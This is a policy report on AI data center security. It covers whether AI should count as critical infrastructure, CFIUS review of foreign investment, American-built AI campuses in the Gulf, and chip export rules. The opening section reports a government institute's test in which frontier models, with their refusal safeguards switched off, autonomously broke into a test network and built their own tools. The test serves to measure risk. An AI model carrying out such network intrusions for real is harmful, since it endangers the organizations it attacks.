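| GPT-6 Astra | Solved 11 of 11 finished runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Solved 12 of 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The newer model's best run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Both Astra models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which the AI Security Institute had not seen before in its test networks. As recently as April, the best result had been on a small, weakly defended network with a planted route. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first to complete that network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, the institute reported at the time.

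Several conditions made the task easier than a real attack. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) gives the fullest list. The institute switched off the safeguards that normally make the models refuse such work. Automated defenses were running, but no security team was watching, so the test can't show whether the models would have been caught. The network was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users, so there was less to search but also fewer ways in. A setup error also gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than the institute intended, though it didn't give them any passwords.

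That error weakens the result as evidence that a model can break in from outside. For a data center, though, an attack that starts inside is realistic. A contractor's infected laptop or a careless tenant could give an attacker much the same access, and the draft's zero-trust advice assumes that someone will eventually get that far.

Zero Energy is not a data center, so the test doesn't show that GPT-6.2 Astra could steal a data center's weights. The more worrying implication is for RAND's security levels, which assume that skilled attackers are scarce and expensive. In this test, a program did original security research for $168, a tiny fraction of the budget RAND assumed for a lone professional. The institute didn't rate Zero Energy on RAND's scale, so the test can't show which level is now inadequate. But a site that was safe from criminal gangs in 2024 may not be safe from gangs that can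 rent a model with this skill or steal its weights.

OpenAI counts a model's cyber abilities as "Critical" if, among other things, it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target given only a general goal. The institute says its results support that rating for both Astra models. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter safeguards and gives a more permissive version only to approved security users, so most people can't repeat the test. Even so, the NCSC's response to the result, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), argues that the progress of frontier models changes the risk calculation for all organizations.

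### Should AI count as critical infrastructure?

Voluntary advice looks weak if the threat is growing this quickly. *The Invisible Backbone*, published in August 2026 by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), argues that the president should declare AI a critical infrastructure sector, alongside the 16 that already exist, such as energy and water. The new sector would cover AI developers, data centers, chipmakers and the services that deliver models to customers.

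Designation as critical infrastructure would bring a lead agency, channels for sharing information about threats, and access to federal help, but it would not by itself make NIST's advice binding. Matt Hayden, a former homeland security official interviewed in *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026), described it as a special category for things the population and economy depend on. Members can get security software, help after an attack, and tailored intelligence, often free. ARI wants Congress to let the executive branch set compulsory minimum security levels for AI infrastructure.

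The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects civilian networks, has proposed four tests for a new sector. AI does better on some than on others.

*Is AI a coherent sector?* ARI's definition ranges from chip factories to chatbots. Hayden thinks it includes many industries that are already critical, and that frontier models could fit within an existing sector such as information technology. Space and cloud computing companies have also asked for their own designations, and the government can't give everyone priority.

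*Would disruption be debilitating?* ARI lists many uses of AI in government, the armed forces, banking and the power grid. In one 2024 survey it cites, 64% of federal employees used AI at least several times a week, but frequent use doesn't prove that they couldn't work without it. The better argument is that a few companies supply the models on which everyone else builds, so one flaw could spread widely. Iranian drone strikes on Amazon data centers have also shown that such sites are targets in war.

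The strongest part of the case is that existing rules leave a gap. Guo and Tomlinson themselves write that AI data centers lack established security standards, and most AI companies have no duty to report a break-in. According to IAPS, OpenAI did not tell the authorities about a significant breach in 2023 because it judged that the attacker was acting alone.

Whether coordination would help depends on who leads it. ARI favors CISA, which already looks after eight sectors. Jessica Maksimov, who co-wrote the report, told Johnson that the agency is equipped to work across the whole government. Hayden expects agencies to fight over the role, since the Commerce and Treasury departments have been more prominent in AI policy under Trump. The signs since then have been poor for CISA. In November, *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) found that the White House had left CISA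 out of its new AI group, and experts warned that this could hamper work with infrastructure operators.

The argument for a duty to report attacks and meet some minimum standard seems stronger than the argument for a new sector. Congress could create those duties without first defining what counts as AI. Free federal services would help a small data center operator, but Google and Microsoft already have large security teams.

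Binding rules have drawbacks. Detailed requirements written for this year's chips might be out of date before a campus opened, and the biggest firms can afford compliance more easily than smaller ones. Rules also guarantee less security than their supporters tend to suggest, since foreign hackers often break into high-security government systems too.

In August 2026 some headlines suggested that the government was moving in the opposite direction. TechRadar's *The White House says it no longer considers data storage* correctly reported that data centers had disappeared from an official list of critical technologies. That list is separate from the 16 critical infrastructure sectors, where data centers never had a sector of their own. It is part of a science and technology strategy that guides research funding, work with allies and export policy. The new version still includes data storage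 and security under another heading and gives AI more prominence, so the change looks more like editing than a demotion.

### Making a voluntary standard binding by contract

Leases and government contracts could make a standard binding without a designation or a new law. IAPS suggests that officials also attach a standard to export approvals, so that foreign buyers of American chips would have to protect them to the same level. Guo and Tomlinson seem to have a similar idea, since they list exporters among those who would benefit from continuous proof that a site complies.

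In the meantime, FAI recommends starting from NIST's strictest published controls for federal systems and noting where AI hardware needs different ones. This would be enough for a first lease at Portsmouth or Paducah, where the developers have not finished their designs and still want something from the government.

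## Foreign money and foreign equipment in US data centers

Foreign investors and equipment suppliers can get access to a data center without breaking in. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of federal departments, reviews the investors. No single body reviews foreign cooling machinery, batteries and control software, and the Trump administration has shelved the rule that would have dealt with them most directly.

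### What CFIUS can review

The Treasury Department chairs CFIUS, whose other members include the departments of Defense, Commerce, Energy, Justice and Homeland Security. Its powers come from Section 721 of the Defense Production Act, the law Trump has also used to support the power grid. CFIUS can review a deal if:

- a foreign buyer gains control of an American business;
- a foreign investor takes a minority stake in a business that deals with critical technology, certain critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data, and also gets a board or observer seat, non-public technical information, or a say in important decisions about those assets;
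- a foreign buyer or tenant acquires land near a listed military site or in certain ports.

Data centers have no category of their own. ArentFox Schiff's *From Server Farms to Security Concerns, Government Oversight Is Redefining Data Center* explains that one can count as a sensitive business if it shares a site with the landing point of an undersea cable, develops export-controlled hardware or AI systems, or holds sensitive personal data on Americans. A campus that only houses Nvidia chips might meet none of these tests, however large it is. *算力即控制权* (高, 2026), a Chinese comparison of investment rules, explains that some European countries go by size instead. The Netherlands requires a filing when any investor, Dutch or foreign, buys at least 30% of the voting rights in a data center of 50 megawatts or more. Germany may review sites as small as 3.5 megawatts.

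New construction is a larger gap in CFIUS review. A foreign company that builds on empty land is generally not buying an American business, so CFIUS can review only the land, and only if it is near a sensitive site. The Saudi company DataVolt, for example, plans to spend about $20 billion on AI data centers and energy infrastructure in the United States. CFIUS may have little to review, depending on where and how the company builds.

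This may help explain why few data center deals appear in the official figures. Only 8 of the 347 filings that CFIUS counted in 2025 concerned computing infrastructure, data processing or web hosting. Some data center deals probably appear under real estate or construction instead, but the number is still small for an industry that expects about $1 trillion of American investment over five years.

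### Filing and deadlines

Most filings are voluntary. A filing is compulsory for certain investments in businesses that make or develop critical technology. It is also compulsory when an investor in which a foreign government holds at least 49% buys at least 25% of the votes in a sensitive business. The penalty for failing to file can reach $5 million or the value of the deal, whichever is higher.

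The parties can start with a declaration, which is a short form, or a notice, which is a full one. The law then limits how long each stage can take:

| Stage | Legal limit | What happened in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Assessment of a declaration | 30 days | CFIUS cleared 92 of 140 and asked for a full notice in 36 |
| Review of a notice | 45 days | 207 notices; those that finished here took 45.4 days on average |
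| Investigation | 45 more days, plus 15 in extraordinary circumstances | 114 notices; those that finished here took 82.8 days on average, counting the review |
| President's decision | 15 days | Two orders to sell a business |

These averages understate how long the process took. They exclude the more than 120 days between October 2025 and April 2026 when government shutdowns stopped the review clock. They also count a deal as two notices if the parties withdrew and refiled it. Parties withdrew 61 notices filed in 2025 and refiled 51 of them, usually because they needed more time to consider security terms.

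CFIUS filings rose to 347 from 325 the year before. This was the first increase since 2022, and all of it came from declarations, according to Clifford Chance's *CFIUS 2025 Annual Report* (2026).

### An invented example

A fund wholly owned by a friendly foreign government wants to pay $2 billion for 30% of an American company that runs three data centers and stores the medical records of two million people. The fund would also get a board seat.

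Because the medical records make this a sensitive business, CFIUS could review a stake of any size that came with a board seat. The parties also have to file, because the fund has a state owner and would hold 30%. If the fund bought 20% and kept the seat, filing would be optional, but CFIUS could still review the deal. If it bought 5% and got no seat, technical information or say in decisions, the rules would not cover the deal.

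The parties skip the declaration, since a state investor and medical data would probably lead to a request for a full notice anyway. During the 45-day review, officials learn that the fund owns a cloud company jointly with a Chinese partner, and they open an investigation. They then propose that:

- the fund's director receive no customer data or technical plans;
- the company keep its network separate from the fund's other businesses;
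- a security officer whom the government has approved oversee the arrangement;
- the fund's staff get permission before visiting a site;
- the company use only approved vendors for certain equipment.

CFIUS imposed all these kinds of terms in 2025. The fund objects to losing access to the technical plans, and on day 88 the parties withdraw the notice and refile it, which starts a new 45-day review. They reach agreement 30 days later, so the deal clears 118 days after CFIUS first accepted the notice. The fund gets its share of the profits, and its director can vote on budgets but cannot see the layout of the server rooms.

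If the talks had failed, the fund could have abandoned the deal or waited for CFIUS to refer it to the president, who can prohibit a purchase or order the buyer to sell.

### How often CFIUS says no

CFIUS rarely stops a deal outright. Of the 207 notices in 2025, 15 ended in approval with a security agreement. In seven cases the parties abandoned the deal because CFIUS could find no terms that would remove the risk, or because they rejected the terms it offered. Clifford Chance notes that the number of effectively blocked deals rose slightly, perhaps because more filings were sensitive, but that most deals still cleared without conditions. Lawyers at Freshfields said the government was becoming less tolerant of security agreements it had already made.

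The clearest recent case in computing is HieFo's 2024 purchase of the chip business of the American company EMCORE for $2.9 million. HieFo is controlled by a Chinese citizen. The business makes chips from indium phosphide, a material used in the optical links that connect data centers and AI hardware. On January 2, 2026, President Trump prohibited the purchase on national security grounds and required HieFo to sell the business.

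Neither the low price nor the completed sale protected HieFo. HSF Kramer's *Observations on the 2025 CFIUS Annual Report* (2026) points out that CFIUS's power to call in a deal never expires. The main reason to file voluntarily is the "safe harbor" that comes with approval, after which CFIUS will not reopen the case unless someone gave it false information or broke a security agreement.

The case is less useful for predicting how CFIUS would treat a friendly investor in a gigawatt campus. CFIUS normally has to keep even the existence of a filing confidential, while the president has to announce a decision publicly, so the cases outsiders can study are mostly the ones that went badly.

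### A fast track for trusted investors

The Trump administration wants more investment from allies and less from China. In May 2025 the Treasury announced a Known Investor Program for investors from allied and partner countries, and began a pilot that year. It asked for public comments in February 2026, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Treasury Seeks Public Input on CFIUS Known Investor Program* (2026). In September, Fitzgerald's *US expects to introduce fast-track foreign investment next year, official says* (2026) reported that an official expected the full program to start in 2027.

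Investors would give the Treasury detailed information about themselves before they had a deal to file, in return for faster treatment. Under the proposed conditions, as summarized in Hughes Hubbard's *CFIUS Seeks Public Input on Proposed Known Investor Program*, an investor would need a history of dealing with CFIUS, a clean compliance record, and proof that it had only limited ties to adversary countries through its owners, managers, staff and suppliers. State funds that invest often could benefit a great deal. Investors from the United Arab Emirates, for example, filed 18 notices in 2025, third behind China and Japan.

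It is unclear how much time this would save. CFIUS comments on draft notices in about five working days, but it uses almost the whole 45-day review even for deals it clears at that stage. Knowing the investor in advance would save time only if officials finished reviews early or sent fewer deals to investigation. They would still have to look at each target, because a fund that can safely own a warehouse might pose a risk as the owner of a server farm.

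Allied investors can also have owners that are hard to identify. CSIS's *Foreign Investment Attraction and CFIUS* describes a German drug company that wanted to buy another German firm with operations in the United States. CFIUS flagged the deal because the buyer was a subsidiary of a Chinese investment firm. An advance questionnaire should reveal such an owner, but a fund may take on new partners after answering, so the Treasury would need to keep the answers up to date.

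### Chillers, batteries and control software

A data center with only American owners may still depend on foreign equipment. Its backup batteries, switchgear, chillers and pumps contain small computers, and building-management software coordinates this equipment. Anyone who controls a manufacturer's remote maintenance connection may be able to stop a pump or raise a temperature setting without access to the servers.

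WilmerHale's *Data Center Security* (2026) describes an attack of this kind on less valuable targets. In October 2026 attackers took over refrigeration controllers at hundreds of French supermarkets and raised the temperature, forcing the affected stores to throw away stock. The incident shows that attackers can do physical damage through cooling controls, but it is not evidence that the manufacturer was involved. A ban on equipment from particular countries would not stop hackers from exploiting a badly protected controller from an allied country.

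WilmerHale advises developers to find out where suppliers design, build, program, update and service each important system, and who ultimately owns each supplier. Checking the brand is not enough, because an American chiller may contain a Chinese controller. The danger varies widely between products. A transformer with no network connection might fail early or be hard to replace, but nobody can switch it off from abroad. It would make sense to be strictest about equipment that accepts remote commands, and to let a supplier connect only while the operator's staff are watching.

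### The rule that Commerce did not write

In February 2026, the administration shelved several technology measures before a planned meeting between Trump and Xi Jinping, including limits the Commerce Department had considered on sales of Chinese equipment for data centers, according to *US China trade detente fuels mothballing of key China tech curbs*, a Reuters report in The Standard. Two sources said that after the two leaders agreed to a trade truce in October 2025, managers told the staff responsible for foreign technology threats to focus on Iran and Russia. Commerce responded that it was actively using its powers to address risks from foreign technology.

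David Feith, who served in both Trump administrations, warned that American data centers could become "remotely controlled islands of Chinese digital sovereignty." The argument for delaying a ban was mostly diplomatic. China had agreed to delay restrictions on exports of rare earths, which American manufacturers need, and Wendy Cutler, a former trade official, said that this leverage limited what Trump could do. The equipment could be dangerous even if a ban would have done more harm than good that spring. But data centers last for many years, so equipment that operators install during a truce will still be there if the truce ends.

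By June, Commerce had not issued a draft, and Morgan Lewis could not tell whether the department still planned to. Commerce may instead use its existing ICTS powers to investigate individual technology deals, following the procedures in BIS's *Commerce Issues Final Rule to Formalize ICTS Program* (2024). Those powers would let it act against a dangerous product, but developers would not know in advance which products to avoid.

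The Federal Communications Commission, the telecommunications regulator, went further in July, when it voted to bar sales of devices containing key hardware from Chinese companies on its security list, such as Huawei and ZTE (CNA, *FCC votes to bar sales of devices with parts from Chinese firms*, 2026). The ban matters for a data center's network gear but does not affect a chiller or battery whose parts come from companies that aren't on the list.

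### The Justice Department's data rule

The Justice Department's Data Security Program limits Chinese, Russian, Iranian, North Korean, Cuban and Venezuelan access to data about the US government, such as the locations of sensitive sites, and to large collections of Americans' personal data. The threshold for a large collection is 100 people for human genomes and 10,000 for health or financial records. Encrypting the records does not exempt them.

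The program bans some transactions, including the sale of such data to buyers in those countries. It allows others, including vendor contracts, employment and investment, only if the company meets federal security requirements. These restricted transactions are the most likely to affect a data center. An operator that stores hospital records could face restrictions if it let a Chinese maintenance company log in to its servers, hired an administrator who lives in China, or sold a stake to a Chinese investor with access to the records. ArentFox Schiff adds that the rule can apply to the sale of a data center or of the company that owns it.

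A site that only trains models on public text may hold very little of this data, while one that runs a medical chatbot could hold a lot. The operator may not know what a customer has stored there, so it needs to ask before choosing who will maintain the servers.

### Do the rules overlap too much?

Morgan Lewis says the separate federal regimes make compliance complex for developers, and states are adding more rules. At least 28 states now restrict foreign ownership of land or critical infrastructure in some form, according to ArentFox Schiff. Since July 2026, Florida has barred utilities from knowingly supplying power to large sites controlled by companies from countries it considers a concern, so a project there could meet every federal requirement and still be refused electricity.

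Defenders of the system can reply that each regime deals with a different risk, and that merging the regimes would not eliminate any of those risks. CFIUS could approve an investor and never learn that the operator later hired a foreign maintenance company. The Justice Department's rule would cover that company if the company had access to personal data, but would not stop it from tampering with a pump.

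## American-built AI campuses in the Gulf

The US government can influence a data center in Abu Dhabi, even though CFIUS has no authority over it, because the site needs American chips and the Commerce Department decides whether they can be exported. During a tour of the Gulf in May 2025, President Trump announced agreements for very large AI data centers in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia. A state-linked company leads the work in each country, while American companies supply the chips and expect to be among the main users.

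### The Abu Dhabi campus

The UAE–US AI Campus would have five gigawatts of capacity, about four times the power of the largest known AI site in late 2026. The US Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) gives its area as 10 square miles and lists nuclear, solar and gas as its energy sources. G42, an Emirati AI company, is building the campus. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, who controls G42, is the UAE's national security adviser and a brother of its president, so the campus's owner is closely tied to the host government.

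The announcement left some doubt about who would run the site. It described a campus operated "in partnership with" several US companies, but Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in it that American companies would operate the data centers. The difference affects who could control the site remotely, because a partner might hold its own administrator accounts. The announcement was clearer about customers. It reserved the computing power for American hyperscalers (the largest cloud companies) and approved cloud providers, and included a promise of stricter identity checks on users.

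The first phase, Stargate UAE, is a one-gigawatt cluster costing $30 billion. UAE Perspectives' *Ambassador Al Otaiba Celebrates UAE-US AI Acceleration Partnership* (2025) lists G42's partners as OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank. Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, has said the cluster could connect every Emirati government agency and commercial institution to the most advanced models. Many end users would therefore be local, even though American companies would sell the service.

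Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus* reports that Khazna, G42's data center subsidiary, had finished the two buildings for the first 200 megawatts by early December 2026. The site was entering commissioning, when engineers test power, cooling and equipment before normal service begins.

### Humain's plans in Saudi Arabia

Humain is a Saudi company that launched in May 2025 and belongs to the Public Investment Fund, the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund. The Saudi newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah reported in September 2026 that Humain plans more than six gigawatts of computing capacity and says the work is on schedule despite the war with Iran. One of its best-known projects is a 500-megawatt data center for xAI, now SpaceXAI, which Elon Musk announced in November 2025. Humain said that month that it planned to buy 600,000 Nvidia chips, according to *Gulf's $AI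 Ambitions at Risk as Nvidia Turmoil Threatens UAE* (Hancock, 2026).

At Stargate UAE's price of $30 billion per gigawatt, six gigawatts would cost $180 billion. The financing announced lately is much smaller. In September Humain was seeking an initial $2.5 billion from investors, and in November it signed the deals described in Arab News' *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026). The sovereign fund could contribute far more, but for now the six gigawatts look more like a goal than a scheduled project.

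At the end of August 2026, systems built on AMD's MI355X chips were already running in Saudi Arabia and serving Humain's customers there and abroad, according to TradeArabia's *AMD, Cisco and HUMAIN expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026). A larger Nvidia installation of about 27,000 GPUs and up to 84 megawatts was due to start in the last quarter of the year, with large-scale deployment from mid-2027.

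Humain has not named all its customers. The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) notes that 50 of the 84 megawatts are for an American customer it could not identify. Arab News' *Nebius becomes Humain's first customer for AI giga campus at Neom* (2026) reports that the cloud company Nebius is the first customer for a planned campus at Neom, on the Red Sea. Nebius rents computing power to other companies, so a reviewer who has approved Nebius still doesn't know who will use the chips.

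### How a chip license became a review of the campus

The Commerce Department can use export licenses for AI chips to review an entire campus, because a campus is nearly useless without the chips. A license formally covers a shipment of goods to a named recipient, but before granting one, the department can ask who owns the site, who will use it, and how guards and software will protect it. It can withhold the chips until it is satisfied with the answers.

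In November 2025, the US Department of Commerce approved the first large batch of chips for the new projects. G42 and Humain could each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, provided they met "rigorous security and reporting requirements," according to the department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*. The statement did not spell out the requirements, but said that BIS, the department's export control bureau, was discussing them with the companies and would monitor compliance. *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026), a note by the law firm Morgan Lewis, gives some idea of what they cover. It reports that certain Emirati companies had built compliance systems to meet American demands on physical security, cybersecurity and diversion, meaning the resale or transfer of chips to someone the license doesn't allow.

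The small size of the batch added to Commerce's influence. OpenAI's data center in Abilene, Texas, runs an estimated 100,000 chips of a slightly older type on a little over 200 megawatts. At that rate, 35,000 chips would use about 70 megawatts, or a third of the capacity of the first two buildings in Abu Dhabi and less than 2% of that of the planned campus. G42 would need many more licenses to fill the campus, and before granting each one, officials could check whether it had kept its earlier promises. Even a finished campus would need new licenses, because operators replace chips and servers every three to six years.

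Before the approval, Reuters reported in *UAE deepens AI links with US after past curbs over China* that the UAE might be allowed 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year. The official statements on the deal did not mention that number, and the November batch was 7% of it.

The two governments had set broader terms in May 2025. The US Department of Commerce's *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation* promised "robust US security standards" for the campus and a working group to monitor progress. The UAE also agreed to bring its national security rules closer to American ones and, according to Reuters, to cut its AI ties with China.

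Under one of the terms, which had little to do with security, the UAE committed to "invest in, build, or finance" American data centers at least as large and powerful as its own. Matching all five gigawatts would cost about $150 billion at Stargate UAE's price per gigawatt, though the wording might let the UAE count a project it only partly funded. The framework also included a promise to make it easier for Emirati funds to invest in the United States.

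The license had some weaknesses as a security review. Outsiders can't read its requirements, so they can't judge whether they are adequate. The Commerce Department also has far less power over chips that have already shipped than over the next batch. And officials who want the investment have a reason to be lenient about the security terms.

### From licenses to a list of approved companies

In July 2026 Commerce largely replaced case-by-case licensing for the main parties in the UAE. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) sets out a list of organizations that can receive advanced chips in the country without a license:

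- Emirati government agencies, including the armed forces, but not state-owned companies or contractors;
- G42 and its cloud company Core42, until April 6, 2027;
- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries.

Everyone else still needs a license or a place on the list. The exemption applies only if the recipient and all the end users are on the list, and the usual bans on dangerous uses and users still apply. A company can apply to BIS to join, and the Commerce Secretary must decide within 30 days after consulting the Secretary of State and the national security adviser.

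After the change, BIS reviews the company rather than the campus. G42's address column is blank, and the rule sets no standard for securing a site or its network. BIS will consider an applicant's "compliance capabilities and track record," so a company's earlier security work still counts. But once on the list, a company no longer has to seek approval for each batch of chips.

G42 and Core42 will lose their exemption in April 2027 unless they "become U.S. companies" or win approval through the ordinary application. Morgan Lewis points out that the rule does not define the phrase. It could mean having American owners and managers, which would transform G42, a company that the UAE's security chief controls. But if a new registration in Delaware is enough, G42 could keep its exemption without any real change in who controls it.

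Commerce justified the upgrade by citing the UAE's help in the war with Iran and its efforts to prevent diversion. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) adds that the UAE had reaffirmed its promise of matching investments.

Most of the controversy came from a sentence in the rule saying that BIS intends to "favorably review" license applications involving MGX, an Emirati state-backed investment firm. CNBC's *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026) reports that MGX had paid for a $2 billion investment in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance with a digital currency issued by a company linked to Trump's family. Senator Elizabeth Warren attacked the decision and called on Lutnick to testify about its security risks. A promise to favor one named applicant is hard to reconcile with case-by-case review, though the payment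 doesn't prove that MGX bought favorable treatment.

The July rule did not extend to Saudi Arabia. Morgan Lewis expects the rule to be the template if Washington upgrades other Gulf countries. Some members of Congress want tighter controls instead, and in November 2026 they pressed for several chip-control bills to be included in the annual defense law. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment told Hancock that Congress has limited direct power over the Gulf deals because the executive branch issues the licenses.

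### The drone strikes of March 2026

On March 1, 2026, soon after the United States and Israel began their air strikes on Iran, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon Web Services facilities, two in the UAE and one in Bahrain. According to Amazon's account, summarized in Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026), the attacks damaged the structures, cut the power, and set off fire suppression systems that caused water damage. Iranian state media said that the Revolutionary Guards had chosen the Bahrain site because it supported American military and intelligence operations.

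Amazon's services in the region were still disrupted more than six months later, according to *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report published by The Straits Times. Cloud companies often protect customers against the loss of one building by keeping copies in another nearby, but this helps much less when an enemy hits several buildings at once.

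In April, Iran's armed forces threatened Stargate UAE in a video that included a map of its supposed location. Two people confirmed to Reuters that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and which Iran had also targeted. This location may make the campus easier to defend, but also puts it beside a target.

Full compliance with a chip license would not have stopped the drones. The Commerce Department can require better locks, staff checks and customer records, and the UAE can promise to enforce them, but neither can control what Iran does. Brookings concludes that physical safety "cannot be guaranteed in a negotiated agreement with the host state." Some of the terms that reassure US officials may even add to the danger, because a site full of American operators and customers is a more attractive target for an enemy of the United States.

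The UAE was revising its plans because of the strikes, according to six people who spoke to Reuters. Four of them said the single campus would probably become a network of data centers across the country. The first gigawatt would go ahead with extra protection. Officials were considering air defenses, blast-resistant concrete and underground buildings, and might put the most sensitive facilities inside mountains. G42 said work was progressing as planned and that it was continuously reviewing the details.

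Spreading out the computers would limit what one attack could destroy, but it would make them harder to supervise. Inspectors would have more buildings to visit, and the operator would have more staff to vet and more network links to protect. Dispersal also works much better for answering users' questions than for a large training run.

### The case for building in the Gulf

Speed is the main commercial argument for building in the Gulf. *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment paper by Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), estimates that a large data center takes about 22 months from approval to running chips in the UAE, compared with 24 in the United States and 42 in Germany. Its financial model of ten countries ranks the UAE first for returns, just ahead of the United States. The estimates do not account for the war.

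Phillips-Robins and colleagues also model two versions of the war's effects. In the milder one, the war delays construction by six months, raises building costs by 10% and adds an annual insurance premium of 0.5% of the investment. Returns in the UAE then fall to 1.7% below those in the United States. In the worse one, the delay is a year, building costs rise by 20% and the insurance premium is 1%, and the UAE drops to sixth place, 7.8% behind.

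Those insurance figures may be too low. The paper cites an estimate that the price of $100 million of war cover in the Gulf rose to $5 million, or 5%, after the fighting started. Insuring all of Stargate UAE at that rate would cost $1.5 billion, if anyone offered that much cover. Prices may well fall again, and an owner could insure only part of the site, but premiums that stayed near that level would do more damage than either scenario assumes.

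The Gulf's energy is plentiful but limited. Zanon (2026) writes in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* that the Abu Dhabi campus, at full size, could use a quarter as much power as the UAE does now. Still, Gulf governments can speed up permits and power plant construction in ways that American developers, facing local bans and slow grid connections, cannot. Gulf governments also have sovereign wealth to invest, which matters to AI developers that depend on private capital.

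Supporters also argue that if the UAE and Saudi Arabia build on Nvidia chips and American cloud services, they will have less reason to buy Chinese ones, and Washington will keep some influence over what they do. In *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026), the Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, describes the November 2025 approvals as part of a policy of "Compute Diplomacy". Another argument is that nearly half of the world's people live within 2,000 miles of the UAE, and nearby servers can respond to them faster.

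Phillips-Robins and colleagues accept much of the economics but want democracies to host the world's AI infrastructure. They warn that authoritarian governments could use it for repression at home and military power abroad. Neither Gulf state is a democracy. The argument for working with them anyway depends on whether they would otherwise turn to Chinese suppliers. If they would, a supervised American campus looks better. But Washington could ask for more in return if China can't yet supply enough good chips for a five-gigawatt site.

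### Four risks of building abroad

An August 2026 Brookings paper sorts the dangers of overseas sites into four kinds. It is the first in a planned nine-month series, so it defines the risks without estimating how likely they are. Google.org, Google's charitable arm, funds the project. Google is on the UAE's list of approved companies and has an interest in the subject, though the paper does not promote building abroad.

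Spies or insiders at a Gulf campus could steal model weights, sabotage equipment, or secretly watch and alter AI systems. They could do this in the United States too, but an operator abroad may have less control over local staff and contractors. The danger depends heavily on what the site does. A campus that serves an older model to local businesses has less worth stealing than one where a developer is training its next model.

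The host government of an American-built campus can use its own laws to demand data or change how the site operates. American management offers only partial protection, because the government has power over both the managers and the machines. In Abu Dhabi, the official responsible for national security also controls the company building the site.

A company that has put a large share of its computing power in one country can't easily move it. In a dispute, the host could, for instance, threaten to withhold permits or power. Brookings compares this with the world's reliance on Taiwan for chips, but grants that AI data centers are unlikely to become so concentrated. The Gulf hosts also depend on American chips and software, which gives Washington leverage over them. The July 2026 rule weakened that leverage by letting approved companies import chips without asking permission each time.

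**Physical attack** was the most speculative of the four risks until March 2026. Brookings doubts that air defenses and reinforced buildings could reliably stop a long campaign of cheap drone attacks or protect the off-site power supply. Physical damage is also harder for a host country to reverse than a bad law or a political threat, because a wrecked data center can't be restored quickly.

Brookings argues that governments should decide which kinds of work can go to which countries, and on what terms. For the Gulf, that reasoning favors sites that run finished models for nearby users and whose work can move to another site if they fail. It weighs against building a training cluster there that has no backup elsewhere and would take the developer years to replace. Neither the public terms of the 2025 agreements nor the July rule distinguishes between these two kinds of site.

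### Trump's threat to tax data centers abroad

On November 20, 2026, Trump said that American technology companies building AI data centers abroad would face "a tremendous tax." His reason was that "China will take all of them," according to an Associated Press report in Newsday, *US tech companies that build AI data centers in other countries* (2026). He did not say how the policy would work and had not yet told the officials who would carry it out.

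Taken literally, the threat contradicts the Gulf agreements. Trump announced the Abu Dhabi campus in person, and the July rule lets eight American companies bring chips to the UAE without a license. A tax would penalize them for using that permission. Who would owe it depends on the meaning of "build," because G42 is the builder in Abu Dhabi and Humain leads the work in Saudi Arabia. A narrow tax might apply to neither company, but one that covered companies that rent, finance or operate foreign sites could apply to OpenAI and Oracle in the UAE and SpaceXAI in Saudi Arabia. It could also apply to Amazon, whose Saudi cloud project was due to launch in 2026 (Combs, 2026, *Saudi Arabia expands AI capacity with AMD and Cisco*).

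A new tax would normally need an act of Congress, but the administration could get much of the same effect faster by refusing licenses or taking names off the UAE list. That would turn the chip controls into a tool for keeping construction in the United States. The Gulf governments might then see less reason to keep financing American data centers or avoiding Chinese suppliers.

The remark may have been aimed mainly at Americans. In the same briefing, Trump urged communities to make developers pay them rather than reject data centers. Ten days later, *The Answer to America's Data Center Problem* (Duncan, Constant and colleagues, 2026) argued for the opposite response to local resistance, building more with foreign partners. Work in Abu Dhabi continued after the threat, and by December 8 Khazna was bringing in crews and equipment for the next phase.

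## The November 2026 US rule on renting chips to Chinese companies

The Commerce Department can ask who will use the chips it licenses for Abu Dhabi, but until late 2026 it had little control over who rented American chips in most other countries. Chinese AI companies could rent chips abroad that they could not legally buy. On November 19, 2026, the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began requiring a license for large rentals of this kind.

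### Why renting stayed legal

In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) started requiring licenses to send the most advanced AI chips to China, and it normally refused them. The requirement also covered chips made in Taiwan, because American export law applies to many foreign goods made with American technology. But a Chinese company could still have chips delivered to a subsidiary in Singapore, for example. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which took effect that November, addressed this with a headquarters test. Exporters needed a license to send the chips anywhere if the recipient's head office or ultimate parent was in China or another country under an American arms embargo.

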